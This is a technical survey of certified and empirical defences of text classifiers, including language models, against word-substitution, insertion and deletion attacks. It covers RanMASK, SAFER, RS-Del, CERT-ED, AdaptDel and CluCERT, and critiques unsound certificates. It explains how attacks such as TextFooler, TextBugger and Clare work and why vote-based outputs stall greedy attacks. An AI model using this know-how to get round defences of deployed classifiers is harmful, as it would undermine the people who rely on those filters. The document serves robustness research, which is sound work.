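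The shortcut matters less as the vote becomes more one-sided. If all copies agree, p is 1 and the two formulas coincide. In the 43-word example, the shortcut lowers the vote share needed for five words from 90.2% to 83.6%. A text whose true vote share lies between these values gets a five-word certificate without a valid proof, though it may still be safe if no set of five words matters enough to change the result. A valid certificate for four words needs 83.4%, so the shortcut adds roughly one word to the certificate at this point in the table.

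When d is 1, a defender could replace the average with a proper worst case by estimating β separately for each word and using an upper bound on the largest value. For five changed words out of 43, there are 962,598 sets of positions to consider, so setting β to 1 is much simpler.

Zeng and colleagues introduced the shortcut in their 2021 preprint and kept it in the 2023 journal article, where the certification procedure sets β to the observed vote share. There seems to be no published discussion of the problem.

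### Later methods with the same kind of bound

Gietz and Kalita use both the theorem and the shortcut for MaskPure, which fills in the masked words before classifying. The theorem still holds because a language model that always fills the same gaps in the same way will turn identical masked copies into identical completed texts, and f will give those texts the same label. But MaskPure's certificates have the same weakness as RanMASK's, because Gietz and Kalita also replace β with the overall vote share.

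They also appear to have inherited the counting error. They report a median certified radius of one word at a masking rate of 10%, but no certificate is possible at that rate because a changed word is visible in 90% of the copies. They conclude from the reported radius that MaskPure at 10% masking matches RanMASK at 40%, with similar accuracy and less computation. The true median is zero for both, so the comparison shows no advantage for either.

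*RobustMask* applies the same kind of bound to search engines. The attacker wants to push a document into the top K results by changing some of its words. The defender gives each document a smoothed score, the average relevance score (from 0 to 1) of randomly masked copies. Copies that hide every changed word keep their old score, so only the remaining share Δ of the copies can raise the average. If the smoothed score of the document in place K exceeds the next one's by more than the largest possible rise, the attacker's document cannot overtake it.

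The largest possible rise is again a product βΔ, but β is now the average score of the attacked document on copies where a changed word is visible. The defender cannot measure β in advance, because the attacker has not yet written the new text. *RobustMask* estimates β from the existing document, on the grounds that it is close to the overall smoothed score. But an attacker will choose words that make the copies showing them score as high as possible, so the only safe value of β without further assumptions is 1.

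The printed theorem also multiplies the bound by 1/C(T, k), where T is the number of words in the document. The proof does not justify this factor, since Δ already accounts for the probability of each mask. For a 58-word passage with six words kept, the factor is about 1 in 40 million, which would reduce the attacker's largest possible gain to almost nothing. This cannot be right, because the average score would rise by the whole of Δ if the new words raised every affected copy's score from 0 to 1.

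The paper's certification procedure also includes the factor. *RobustMask* reports that it can certify more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their content. Unless the experiments used a different formula from the printed one, this figure has no valid proof. The method may still make attacks harder in practice, even if the certificate is unsound.

### Changes that the certificate does not cover

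Even a sound certificate, with β = 1 and the count corrected, doesn't cover several kinds of change. The most obvious is an attack that changes more than the certified number of words, though the classifier may well withstand some of these attacks. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 changed pixels, while the attack they tried needed to change a median of 31. The gap is probably due partly to a conservative bound and partly to the limits of the attack.

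The certificate also takes no account of meaning, so it covers every replacement of up to d words, including those that should change the label. If "good" becomes "bad" in a review, the predicted label should change, so a large certified radius would be undesirable for short reviews. The guarantee suits long news stories better, because their topic rarely depends on one word.

The certificate does not cover insertions and deletions because the proof pairs copies by position. Suppose an attacker adds "Honestly" to the front of "I really like the movie" and drops the last word. The result, "Honestly I really like the", has the same length as the original but differs from it at all five positions, so two small edits produce the largest possible Hamming distance. If the attacker only adds a word, the lengths differ and the Hamming distance is undefined.

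Some spelling attacks get around the certificate in the same way. The certificate covers any misspelling that stays within one word, however many letters the attacker changes. But TextBugger can also insert a space into a word, which splits it in two and shifts every word after it.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that RanMASK could in theory cover insertions. One would add a blank symbol to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word, and treat each insertion as a replaced blank. The proof would then connect the attacked text with the padded original, but it would not show that the padded original gets the same label as the unpadded one, which has fewer words and therefore a different set of masked copies.

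The RanMASK paper acknowledges that its method offers no certificate against deletions, because the defender cannot know which words are missing or how many. Huang and colleagues take the stricter view that a single inserted word voids a certificate based on substitutions. Their method deletes words at random instead of masking them, so the copies no longer show each word's original position.

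## Replacing or deleting words instead of masking them

RanMASK's certificate covers only a few changed words, but it holds whatever the attacker replaces them with. Replacing words with random synonyms can instead give a guarantee that covers changes to every word of a text at once, provided that each new word comes from a known list of synonyms. Random deletion gives a guarantee that also covers words the attacker inserts or removes.

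### SAFER: random synonyms

The replacements have to be close in meaning to the original words, because arbitrary words quickly obscure a text's meaning. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that random replacements reduced the accuracy of a classifier that reads a prompt together with an image from 100% to 76% at a corruption rate of 10%, and to 32% at 25%. RanMASK can hide nine tenths of a news item and still label most items correctly. The tasks differ, but random words likely do more harm because they look like part of the message, whereas a mask shows where a word is missing.

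*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) therefore draws its replacements from words of similar meaning. It measures similarity with GloVe vectors, lists of numbers computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. It also adjusts the vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word x then gets two sets.

- The synonym set S(x) contains the words that the attacker may put in place of x. These are x itself and every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of x.
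- The perturbation set P(x) contains the words that the defender may put in place of x. To build it, Ye and colleagues collect the synonyms of x, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on until the group stops growing. They keep the 100 words in the group that are most similar to x, or the whole group if it is smaller.

To make each copy, the defender independently replaces every word x in the text with a word drawn from P(x), where each member is equally likely. P(x) includes x itself, so a word without synonyms never changes, while a word with a full set stays the same in only one copy in a hundred on average. As with RanMASK, the base classifier is trained on texts altered in the same way, and the defence outputs the label with the most votes.

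### How overlapping sets give a certificate

Suppose the attacker replaces x with its synonym x′. The defender now draws from P(x′) instead of P(x). If the two sets share 90 of their 100 words, then 90% of the draws could just as well have come from the original. Let q(x) be the overlap for the attacker's best choice of synonym:

q(x) = min |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|, over all x′ in S(x)

The draws for different words are independent, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change all L words of the text, the share of copies that the attack can affect is at most

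Q = 1 − q(x₁) · q(x₂) · … · q(x_L)

Q plays the same role as Δ in the masking certificate. The winning label can lose at most Q of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most Q, so the winning label is safe if it leads by more than 2Q. For example, if three words have overlaps of 95%, 90% and 80% and all the others have 100%, then Q is 31.6%. With two labels, the winner needs more than 81.6% of the votes.

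At first sight this looks hopeless for a long review. If each of 200 words had an overlap of 99%, the product would be only 13%, and no vote could be large enough. The way the sets are built avoids this problem in many cases. A word and its synonyms always belong to the same group, so if the group has at most 100 words, they all have the same perturbation set. Their overlap is then 100%, and the attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another. Only words from larger groups add to Q. (The construction also makes P(x) and P(x′) equal in size, which the proof requires.)

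The size limit, K, therefore matters a lot. Ye and colleagues varied K on IMDB with a small convolutional network as the base classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the system labels correctly and certifies.

| Size limit K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

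The sets of neighbouring words overlap too little when the limit is low. With a high limit, nearly every correct prediction gets a certificate, but fewer predictions are correct, presumably because a long chain of synonyms can end far from the original word.

With BERT as the base classifier and K = 100, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. Ye and colleagues classified 5,000 copies per text and allowed a 1% chance of error, so the measured lead has to exceed 2Q by almost 5 percentage points. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, the small network reached only 24.9%, though still more than the 14.0% reached by the best earlier method they tested, which tracks the range of possible values through every layer of the network.

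Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler against an undefended BERT, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. They conclude that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. This follows only if the attack takes all its substitutes from S(x).

### When the attacker uses a different list

Li and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. In their benchmark, the attacker found synonyms with the adjusted word vectors, while SAFER built its sets from plain GloVe vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's list still appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. They then repeated the test with SAFER using the attacker's list. All the SAFER results below come from AG News, with BERT as the base classifier and score averaging.

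| System | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| SAFER with its own list | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| SAFER with the attacker's list | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% |

SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler fell by about 15 points when it used its own synonym list instead of the attacker's. Two other defences that train on synonym lists lost 16 and 11 points in the same comparison. RanMASK, which needs no list, had 37.9% accuracy under TextFooler, so on this dataset SAFER is ahead only if the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses, and recommend that researchers report results without a shared list.

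The 15 points may overstate the effect of the mismatch alone, because SAFER's own list was probably worse as well as different. Plain GloVe vectors often place antonyms such as "good" and "bad" close together, since they appear in similar contexts. SAFER can still be useful despite a mismatch. On IMDB, with its own list, it kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 22.0% for RanMASK. But its certificate no longer holds, because the proof fails if the attacker uses even one word from outside S(x).

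### Random synonyms in training and in detection

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, replace words with random synonyms. During training, the classifier sees each text with new substitutions on every pass through the data. In use, the system classifies one randomly altered copy of the input, without a vote over several copies. On IMDB with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, rose from 26.3% to 82.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. Some of the gain under attack may arise because the answers vary between queries and mislead the attack, as Moon and colleagues found with single masked copies.

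Disagreement between the labels for a text and its altered copies can also be used to detect attacks. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, make 25 copies of each text, replace 60% or 80% of the words in each copy with random synonyms (leaving very common words alone), and add up the classifier's scores for each label. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the text itself, the system flags the text as adversarial. The method works with an existing classifier without retraining. The system returns the label with the highest total whether or not it flags the text, so its predictions are those of a smoothed classifier with score averaging.

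### Why deleting words covers insertions

Masking gives no guarantee against insertions because a masked copy shows where each surviving word stood. In the earlier example, an attacker turns "I really like the movie" into "Honestly I really like the". If only "I" and "like" survive, the masked copy of the original is "I ■ like ■ ■", and the masked copy of the altered text is "■ I ■ like ■". The base classifier can give these different labels. If the defender deletes words instead of masking them, both copies read "I like" and must get the same label.

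*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a certificate. It deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability δ, the deletion rate, and closes the gaps. The proof compares the copies of the two texts as follows.

1. Find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In the example, it is "I really like the".
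2. Consider only the copies that have lost every word outside this series. For the original, these are the copies without "movie", a share δ of the total. For the altered text, they are the copies without "Honestly", also a share δ.
3. What is left in these copies is a random selection from the same four words, so each possible copy is equally likely under either text and gets the same label.
4. The attacker can therefore take votes only from the other copies, a share of 1 − δ. At a deletion rate of 90%, that is 10%.

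If the two texts differ in length, the shared copies are no longer equally likely under both. Every inserted word has to disappear from a copy before it can match a copy of the original, which makes the match rarer by a factor of δ. Suppose the attacker inserts a words, removes b and replaces s. If p is the winning label's vote share before the attack, then its share afterwards, p′, satisfies

p′ ≥ δ^(a − b) · (p − 1 + δ^(b + s))

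For a fixed number of edits r, the lowest value comes from replacing r words. A bound that covers every mixture of edits is therefore

p′ ≥ p − (1 − δ^r)

The label is safe as long as the right-hand side stays above one half. The certified radius is log(1.5 − p) / log δ, rounded down, where p is again a lower bound estimated from a sample of copies. The radius is now measured in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

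A defence that only deletes can also protect against insertions. Huang and colleagues explain that the random changes can differ from the attacker's as long as they make the copies of two similar texts hard to tell apart. Deletion does this by reducing both texts to fragments they have in common.

The table shows the vote share that the bound requires at a deletion rate of 90%. The last column repeats the corresponding figures for RanMASK on a 43-word text with 90% of the words masked and β = 1.

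| Edits | Any mixture | Insertions only | Deletions only | RanMASK, substitutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 60.0% | over 55.6% | over 55.0% | over 59.3% |
| 3 | over 77.1% | over 68.6% | over 63.6% | over 75.9% |
| 5 | over 91.0% | over 84.7% | over 70.5% | over 90.2% |
| 7 | impossible | impossible | over 76.1% | impossible |

RS-Del thus needs almost the same vote share as RanMASK for a guarantee that covers many more kinds of change. However, the base classifier's input no longer shows where the remaining words stood in the original text or how long that text was.

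Huang and colleagues designed RS-Del to detect malicious software, treating each file as a sequence of bytes. Attackers often insert bytes into such files, so a certificate that covers only substitutions would be of little use. On one set of Windows programs, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. RS-Del certified 91% of the files against any 128 edits. For comparison, they ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule.

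The deletion rate δ limits the certified radius. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify r edits unless δ^r is above one half, which allows at most 6 edits at a rate of 90%, 13 at 95%, 22 at 97% and 68 at 99%. Huang and colleagues measured median radii equal to these limits at all four rates. For most files, the vote was evidently so close to unanimous that only the deletion rate limited the certificate.

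### CERT-ED: random deletion for text

CERT-ED applies random deletion to the words of a text and extends the proof to more than two labels. Huang and colleagues use the gap between the two leading labels instead of requiring a majority. If their vote shares are p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is the largest whole number r for which

δ^r ≥ 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2

This is Levine and Feizi's runner-up rule again, with 1 − δ^r in place of Δ.

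Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets: AG News, IMDB, SpamAssassin (spam detection), and two collections of unreliable news, LUN and SatNews. They argue that attackers have more reason to target spam and unreliable-news filters than to get a film review mislabelled. Both defences used RoBERTa with the same training settings where possible. The table gives RanMASK's figure first and CERT-ED's second, at the best of three masking or deletion rates.

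| Dataset | Average length | Rate | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Texts covered (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 80% | 93.9% / 93.3% | 2 / 2 | 10^12.3 / 10^12.7 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 90% | 86.9% / 88.3% | 2 / 2 | 10^14.0 / 10^14.5 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 words | 90% | 97.7% / 97.8% | 6 / 6 | 10^37.5 / 10^38.7 |
| LUN | 270 words | 90% | 97.9% / 98.3% | 6 / 6 | 10^34.5 / 10^37.9 |
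| SatNews | 385 words | 95% | 90.1% / 92.1% | 7 / 8 | 10^47.1 / 10^54.8 |

CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy and covered more texts than RanMASK on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, AG News, where the texts are short, RanMASK was more accurate and had a larger median radius (four words against three edits) at rates of 90% and 95%. Huang and colleagues suggest that position and length carry useful information in a short text, while the number of masks in a long one may confuse the classifier. One result on IMDB fits this explanation. With 95% of the words masked, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between two labels, while CERT-ED still had 85.6% with 95% deleted.

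### Comparing radii in two different distances

A radius of two covers more texts for CERT-ED than for RanMASK. RanMASK's guarantee covers every text that differs from the original in at most two positions, while CERT-ED's covers every text produced by any combination of up to two word insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the radii are equal, CERT-ED's guarantee is therefore stronger. If RanMASK's radius is larger, as on AG News at the higher rates, each guarantee may cover texts that the other does not, so the radii alone are not enough to tell which is better.

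Huang and colleagues therefore count the texts that each certificate covers. They assume RoBERTa's vocabulary size of 50,265 entries. For a 38-word text, a radius of one covers about 1.9 million texts in Hamming distance and about 3.9 million in edit distance, because there are roughly as many ways to insert a word as to replace one. The count is exact for RanMASK but is a lower bound for CERT-ED, typically too low by about a factor of ten.

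This puts the two methods on one scale, but the differences are easy to overrate. On SatNews, CERT-ED's median certificate covers nearly 50 million times as many texts as RanMASK's, yet its radius is eight and RanMASK's is seven. Each additional edit in a long text multiplies the count by a million or so. Nearly all the texts counted are nonsense, since any vocabulary entry may appear in any position, and they are useless to an attacker who wants to deceive human readers. CERT-ED's certificate, like RanMASK's, also ignores meaning, so a CERT-ED radius of one guarantees that inserting "not" into a review won't change the label.

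### CERT-ED under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked both systems, with masking and deletion rates of 90%. They ran five attacks on five datasets, once directly against the defended system and once using texts that had already fooled an undefended classifier. They report that CERT-ED kept the higher accuracy in 38 of these 50 settings, including 20 of the 25 direct ones, though their printed results show 19 direct ones.

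CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on every dataset under the direct attacks that replace words or alter letters. On AG News, for example, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK. But it did worse than RanMASK on AG News, IMDB and SpamAssassin against Clare and BAE-I, two attacks that can insert words, even though its certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. Under Clare on AG News, accuracy was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK.

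The time limit on attacks may explain this. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED classifies texts about three times as fast as RanMASK because its copies are much shorter, so the attacker could try more edits against CERT-ED. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either system ran out of time, so CERT-ED's 2-point lead there is just its lead in clean accuracy. Limiting queries instead of time would have made the comparison fairer.

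### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

CERT-ED uses one deletion rate for all texts, which suits neither short nor long ones. At a rate of 90%, a 20-word text keeps two words on average, and about one copy in eight is empty. A 1,000-word email keeps about 100 words, probably far more than the classifier needs to recognise spam, but its certificate still cannot exceed six edits. This limit matters in practice, because the median radius on SpamAssassin and LUN is exactly six.

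Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length. For a text of n words, the deletion rate is

δ(n) = max(δ_min, 1 − k/n)

The constant k is set so that a text of average length gets the minimum deletion rate δ_min. Longer texts keep about k words. With an average length of 230 words and a minimum rate of 90%, k is 23, so a 1,000-word email loses 97.7% of its words. A unanimous vote on that email could withstand 29 replaced words, compared with six at a 90% rate.

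Texts shorter than average stay at the minimum deletion rate. A lower rate would preserve more of their words but shrink the certificate, and at 50% or below the method cannot certify even one replaced word. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group.

A varying rate complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The ratio between a shared copy's probabilities under the original and altered texts is then no longer fixed, but depends on how many words the copy keeps. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the winning label's votes come from the copies that lose the most probability. They then check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r, and increase r until a combination fails. The printed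 procedure wrongly returns the value of r at which the check failed, as RanMASK's does, but the accompanying explanation gives the correct rule, so the experiments may well have used it.

The tests of both versions used SpamAssassin, IMDB, LUN and Yelp (reviews with five labels). The mean certified radius was on average over 50% larger than with the earlier methods, and clean accuracy was at most 2% lower. The median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, or roughly five more edits on texts of this length. The gains were largest for long texts. On the shorter half of the Yelp reviews, results were mixed, and the advantage over CERT-ED and RanMASK was moderate at best.

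AdaptDel sets its deletion rate by text length alone. Two 200-word texts get the same rate even if one repeats its point in every sentence and the other makes it once, so a rate that also depends on content would probably work better.

### CluCERT: synonyms for large language models

*CluCERT* (2025) also replaces words with synonyms, but uses a large language model as the base classifier. Its four-step method needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models whose parameters are secret.

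1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The system makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text. In each, it picks random positions and replaces the words there with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings, or with words that have similar vectors.
3. It converts each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors together, and discards every copy outside the largest group.
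4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the majority wins.

The certified-radius tests used ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The baselines were RanMASK and the self-denoising method of Ji and colleagues, in which the language model itself fills in the masked words. Both baselines also worked on shortened texts. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
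|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These figures are average certified radii, measured in words. Most of the improvement over self-denoising comes from the dictionary synonyms, and grouping adds about a tenth of a word. In a separate test on AG News with Vicuna, an open model, TextBugger succeeded 47.1% of the time against RanMASK, 34.4% against self-denoising and 29.8% against CluCERT. CluCERT's clean accuracy was 84.3%, about the same as with self-denoising.

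The attack results are encouraging, but the certified radii have no valid proof behind them. *CluCERT* uses the theorem for masking, which relies on the copies of the original and altered texts being identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't hide it completely, because the synonym depends on the word. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", copies that replace this word will contain a synonym of "rude", so the attacker's choice still influences them. SAFER's proof deals with this problem by measuring how far the two sets of replacements overlap, but *CluCERT* has no such step.

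If the system discards half of the copies when grouping them, an attacker who can affect 20% of all copies may control 40% of those that remain, but the certificate still uses the 20%. The calculation also replaces an unknown worst-case factor with the overall vote share, as RanMASK does with β. The radius applies to the shortened text, not the one the user submitted. An attacker who changes one word of the original could alter the ranking in the first step and so change several of the words the classifier sees.

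*CluCERT* reports a speedup of about 6.8 times over self-denoising for 1,000 copies, mainly because a dictionary lookup replaces a call to the language model. Labelling still takes one call for each copy that remains after the grouping, which can mean hundreds of calls to a commercial model for a single short text.

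## Averaging scores or counting votes

All these defences combine many outputs into one, by majority vote or by averaging scores. In published tests, the choice between the two has changed accuracy under attack by more than 40 percentage points.

### Two rules and what they reveal

Suppose the defender has made n copies of a text, and let z_c(i) be the raw score that the base classifier f gives to label c on copy i. Score averaging returns the label with the highest average score,

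argmax_c (1/n) · [z_c(1) + z_c(2) + … + z_c(n)]

Majority vote finds the top label for each copy, then returns the most common one. The names used in the papers on text for the two rules, "logits-summed" and "majority-vote" ensemble, come from *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020).

The rules also give an attacker different information. Averaging returns confidence values computed from the average scores, while voting returns each label's share of the votes. The invented example below follows a positive film review through two word substitutions, with five copies per query. Each number is the "positive" score minus the "negative" score on one copy, so a minus sign means that f labels the copy negative.

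| Text | Five copies | Average lead | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3, +2, +3, +2, +3 | +2.6, positive | 5–0, positive |
| One word changed | +2, +1, +2, +1, +2 | +1.6, positive | 5–0, positive |
| Two words changed | +1, +1, +1, +1, −6 | −0.4, negative | 4–1, positive |

The first substitution lowers the average lead from 2.6 to 1.6, so an attacker who sees averaged scores knows to keep it. The vote is 5–0 before and after, so an attacker who sees only vote shares learns nothing. After the second substitution the two rules return different labels, because one very confident copy outweighs the other four in the average. It is also possible for the vote to be wrong and the average right, if three copies lean slightly towards the wrong label and two lean strongly towards the right one.

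Devvrit and colleagues prefer voting because of such overconfident members. They combined three image classifiers, each trained by a different method to resist attacks. When they summed the classifiers' scores, accuracy under attack was 51.9%. Two of the three classifiers labelled about 66% of the attacked images correctly, but the third labelled only 48.8% correctly, and its scores shifted the total towards the wrong label. With a majority vote, accuracy was about 57%, even under attacks the team had designed to defeat voting.

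That gain is probably real, but it may not carry over to text defences, which run one classifier on many copies of the input. When Devvrit and colleagues combined three classifiers trained by the same method, accuracy under their strongest attacks was 56.4% with summed scores and 54.9% with a vote. This gives no sign that voting helps when the members are alike, though it doesn't show that voting is worse, because the attacks on the two systems differed somewhat.

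One clear advantage of voting is that the certificates described earlier apply only to votes. An attacker who can affect 10% of the copies can take away at most 10% of the votes. Raw scores have no upper limit, so the same 10% of copies could in principle move the average by any amount.

### Why a greedy attack gets stuck

At a masking rate of 5%, RanMASK hides two words of a 43-word news item in each copy. The copies are almost identical, so the classifier f usually gives them all the same label and the vote is 100–0. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, which alters far more of the text, but its classifier has learned to treat those synonyms alike, so its votes are just as one-sided.

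If TextFooler attacks such a system and the vote stays at 100–0 no matter which word TextFooler deletes, every word has an importance of zero and the ranking is arbitrary.

The attack then tries substitutes for one word at a time. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, it keeps a substitute only if the label flips or the correct label's score falls. If the vote stays 100–0 for every substitute, the attack keeps the original word and moves to the next. Small effects that don't change a vote therefore never accumulate. Unless some substitute changes at least one vote, TextFooler reaches the end of the text having tested only single-word changes, and fails.

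Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how one-sided the answers were on 1,000 AG News items at the start of a TextFooler attack. Entropy is zero when one label has all the votes and grows as the votes spread out. The last column shows how 100 copies could vote to give about the same entropy, assuming natural logarithms.

| System | Average entropy | Comparable vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.006 | nearly always 100–0 |
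| RanMASK, 5% masked | 0.025 | between 100–0 and 99–1 |
| RanMASK, 10% masked | 0.036 | between 100–0 and 99–1 |
| RanMASK, 50% masked | 0.102 | 98–2 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 0.587 | 85–5–5–5 |

One dissenting vote out of 100 gives an entropy of 0.056. If SAFER's average of 0.006 comes from votes over 100 copies, at most about one text in nine had any dissent. At 90% masking there is usually some disagreement, so changing one word can alter the vote count.

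### The size of the gap

If this explanation is right, replacing averaged scores with votes should help a great deal when the copies are lightly altered and much less when they are heavily masked. Two sets of results on AG News, both with BERT as the base classifier, fit that prediction. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| System | Li and colleagues, averaging | Li and colleagues, voting | Zeng and colleagues, averaging | Zeng and colleagues, voting |
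|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5% | 68.6% | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 51.9% |

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, voting adds about 47 points for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5% masking, but only 10 points for RanMASK at 90% masking. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, voting adds 52 points for SAFER, 55 for RanMASK at 5% masking, and about 5 for RanMASK at 90% masking.

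The two papers report identical voting figures and attack success rates for SAFER and for 5% masking. The teams share several members, so Li and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. If so, the 47-point gap for SAFER compares tests with different synonym lists. Zeng and colleagues let SAFER use the attacker's list, while the 31.8% comes from a test in which it had its own. With the attacker's list and averaging, Li and colleagues measured 46.6%, which would reduce the gap to 32 points. The gap is large in every pairing, but its exact size is uncertain.

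SAFER's results under other attacks also suggest that synonyms contribute little to its high score. DeepWordBug misspells words, which random synonyms are not designed to counter. Under this attack, SAFER had 78.4% accuracy with voting, almost the same as under TextFooler, but 31.9% with averaging. The undefended classifier had 16.6%.

RSMI, which masks a few influential words and adds noise inside the model, shows a similar gap between voting and averaging. Moon and colleagues tested both against the TextFooler attack. On AG News, voting gave higher accuracy than averaging by 22.2 points with BERT, reaching 85.4%, and by 12.0 points with RoBERTa, reaching 86.1%.

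### How the masking rate changes the picture

Zeng and colleagues also varied RanMASK's masking rate from 5% to 90% on AG News, training five classifiers for each setting. With score averaging, accuracy under attack generally rises with the masking rate and jumps between rates of 70% and 90%. With voting, accuracy falls sharply as the rate goes from 5% to 30%, then climbs as the rate increases to 90%. The pattern is much the same under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

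Two separate effects would explain why the defence weakens and then strengthens as masking increases. At 5% masking, the copies agree so closely that a greedy attack cannot tell which edits help. At 30%, the copies agree less, so the attack can make progress, and the masks still hide too few of its edits to stop it. Higher masking rates hide more of the edits, and this protection also appears with score averaging.

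The jump between masking rates of 70% and 90% fits Levine and Feizi's argument that masking works when most copies contain no changed word. In the earlier example of a 40-word text with four changed words, the share of such copies rises from 22% to 64% between these two rates. If partial edits often fail, as Zeng and colleagues argue, masking should also help at moderate rates. It does help somewhat, but averaging works best when most copies contain no changed word.

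A defender who chose the masking rate by looking at votes alone could easily choose a bad one. In the comparison with SAFER, RanMASK's highest accuracy under TextFooler was 71.4%, from a version that hides 5% of the words and favours hiding improbable ones. At that rate, the method cannot certify any text against even one changed word. Zeng and colleagues warn about this and put the best rate for AG News at around 90%, whichever rule the system uses.

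The same concern applies to their rule of masking improbable words more often, which roughly doubled accuracy under attack on SST-2. They tested it only with voting. The rule tends to hide the same words in every copy, which makes the copies more alike and perhaps the votes more one-sided. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the attacker less information, and a test with averaged scores would show how much.

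### An exception on film reviews

Voting was not always better than averaging. Zeng and colleagues found that averaging worked better against two of three attacks when they tested RoBERTa on IMDB with 30% of the words masked.

| Attack | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 62.0% | 66.0% |

They offer no specific explanation, and the differences may be due to chance. Every accuracy they report for IMDB is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews rather than the 1,000 used elsewhere. The differences would then be only 11, 10 and 8 reviews.

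Voting can still help a lot on long reviews. On IMDB, RSMI gained 20.8 points under TextFooler with BERT and 8.5 with RoBERTa when Moon and colleagues switched from averaging to voting. But with RanMASK at 30% masking, voting did not hide enough from the attacker to stop TextFooler from succeeding on most of the reviews.

### A harder problem or a hidden signal

The 47-point gap at a masking rate of 5% can hardly be a real improvement, because the copies are nearly identical at that rate and the two rules should almost always agree on the label. The vote might still correct some errors that the average makes, as in the example with one overconfident copy.

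More likely, the adversarial texts still exist and TextFooler fails to find them. With averaging, RanMASK at 5% masking scores 21.5% in Li and colleagues' benchmark, barely above the 19.1% for undefended BERT. Masking two words in a news item therefore gives almost no protection when the attacker can see small changes in the scores. A company could presumably get most of the benefit of voting without random copies, by making the ordinary classifier report 100% confidence in whatever label it chooses.

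A cleaner test would compare two systems that count votes the same way, one reporting the vote shares and the other reporting full confidence in the winning label. Both would return the same label for the same copies, so any difference in accuracy under attack would come from the scores the attacker can see.

Image researchers call a similar problem gradient masking. A white-box attacker follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Some defences distort the gradient so that it no longer leads towards nearby adversarial images, even though those images still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. In much the same way, a vote stuck at 100–0 doesn't show an attacker who relies on scores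 which changes to the text are helping.

If voting made the classifier itself much more robust, one would also expect a large difference in certificates, which don't depend on an attacker's search. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) compared the two rules for combining several image classifiers inside a smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, usually in favour of averaging. This is far smaller than the 47-point gap, although the paper combined different models rather than random copies.

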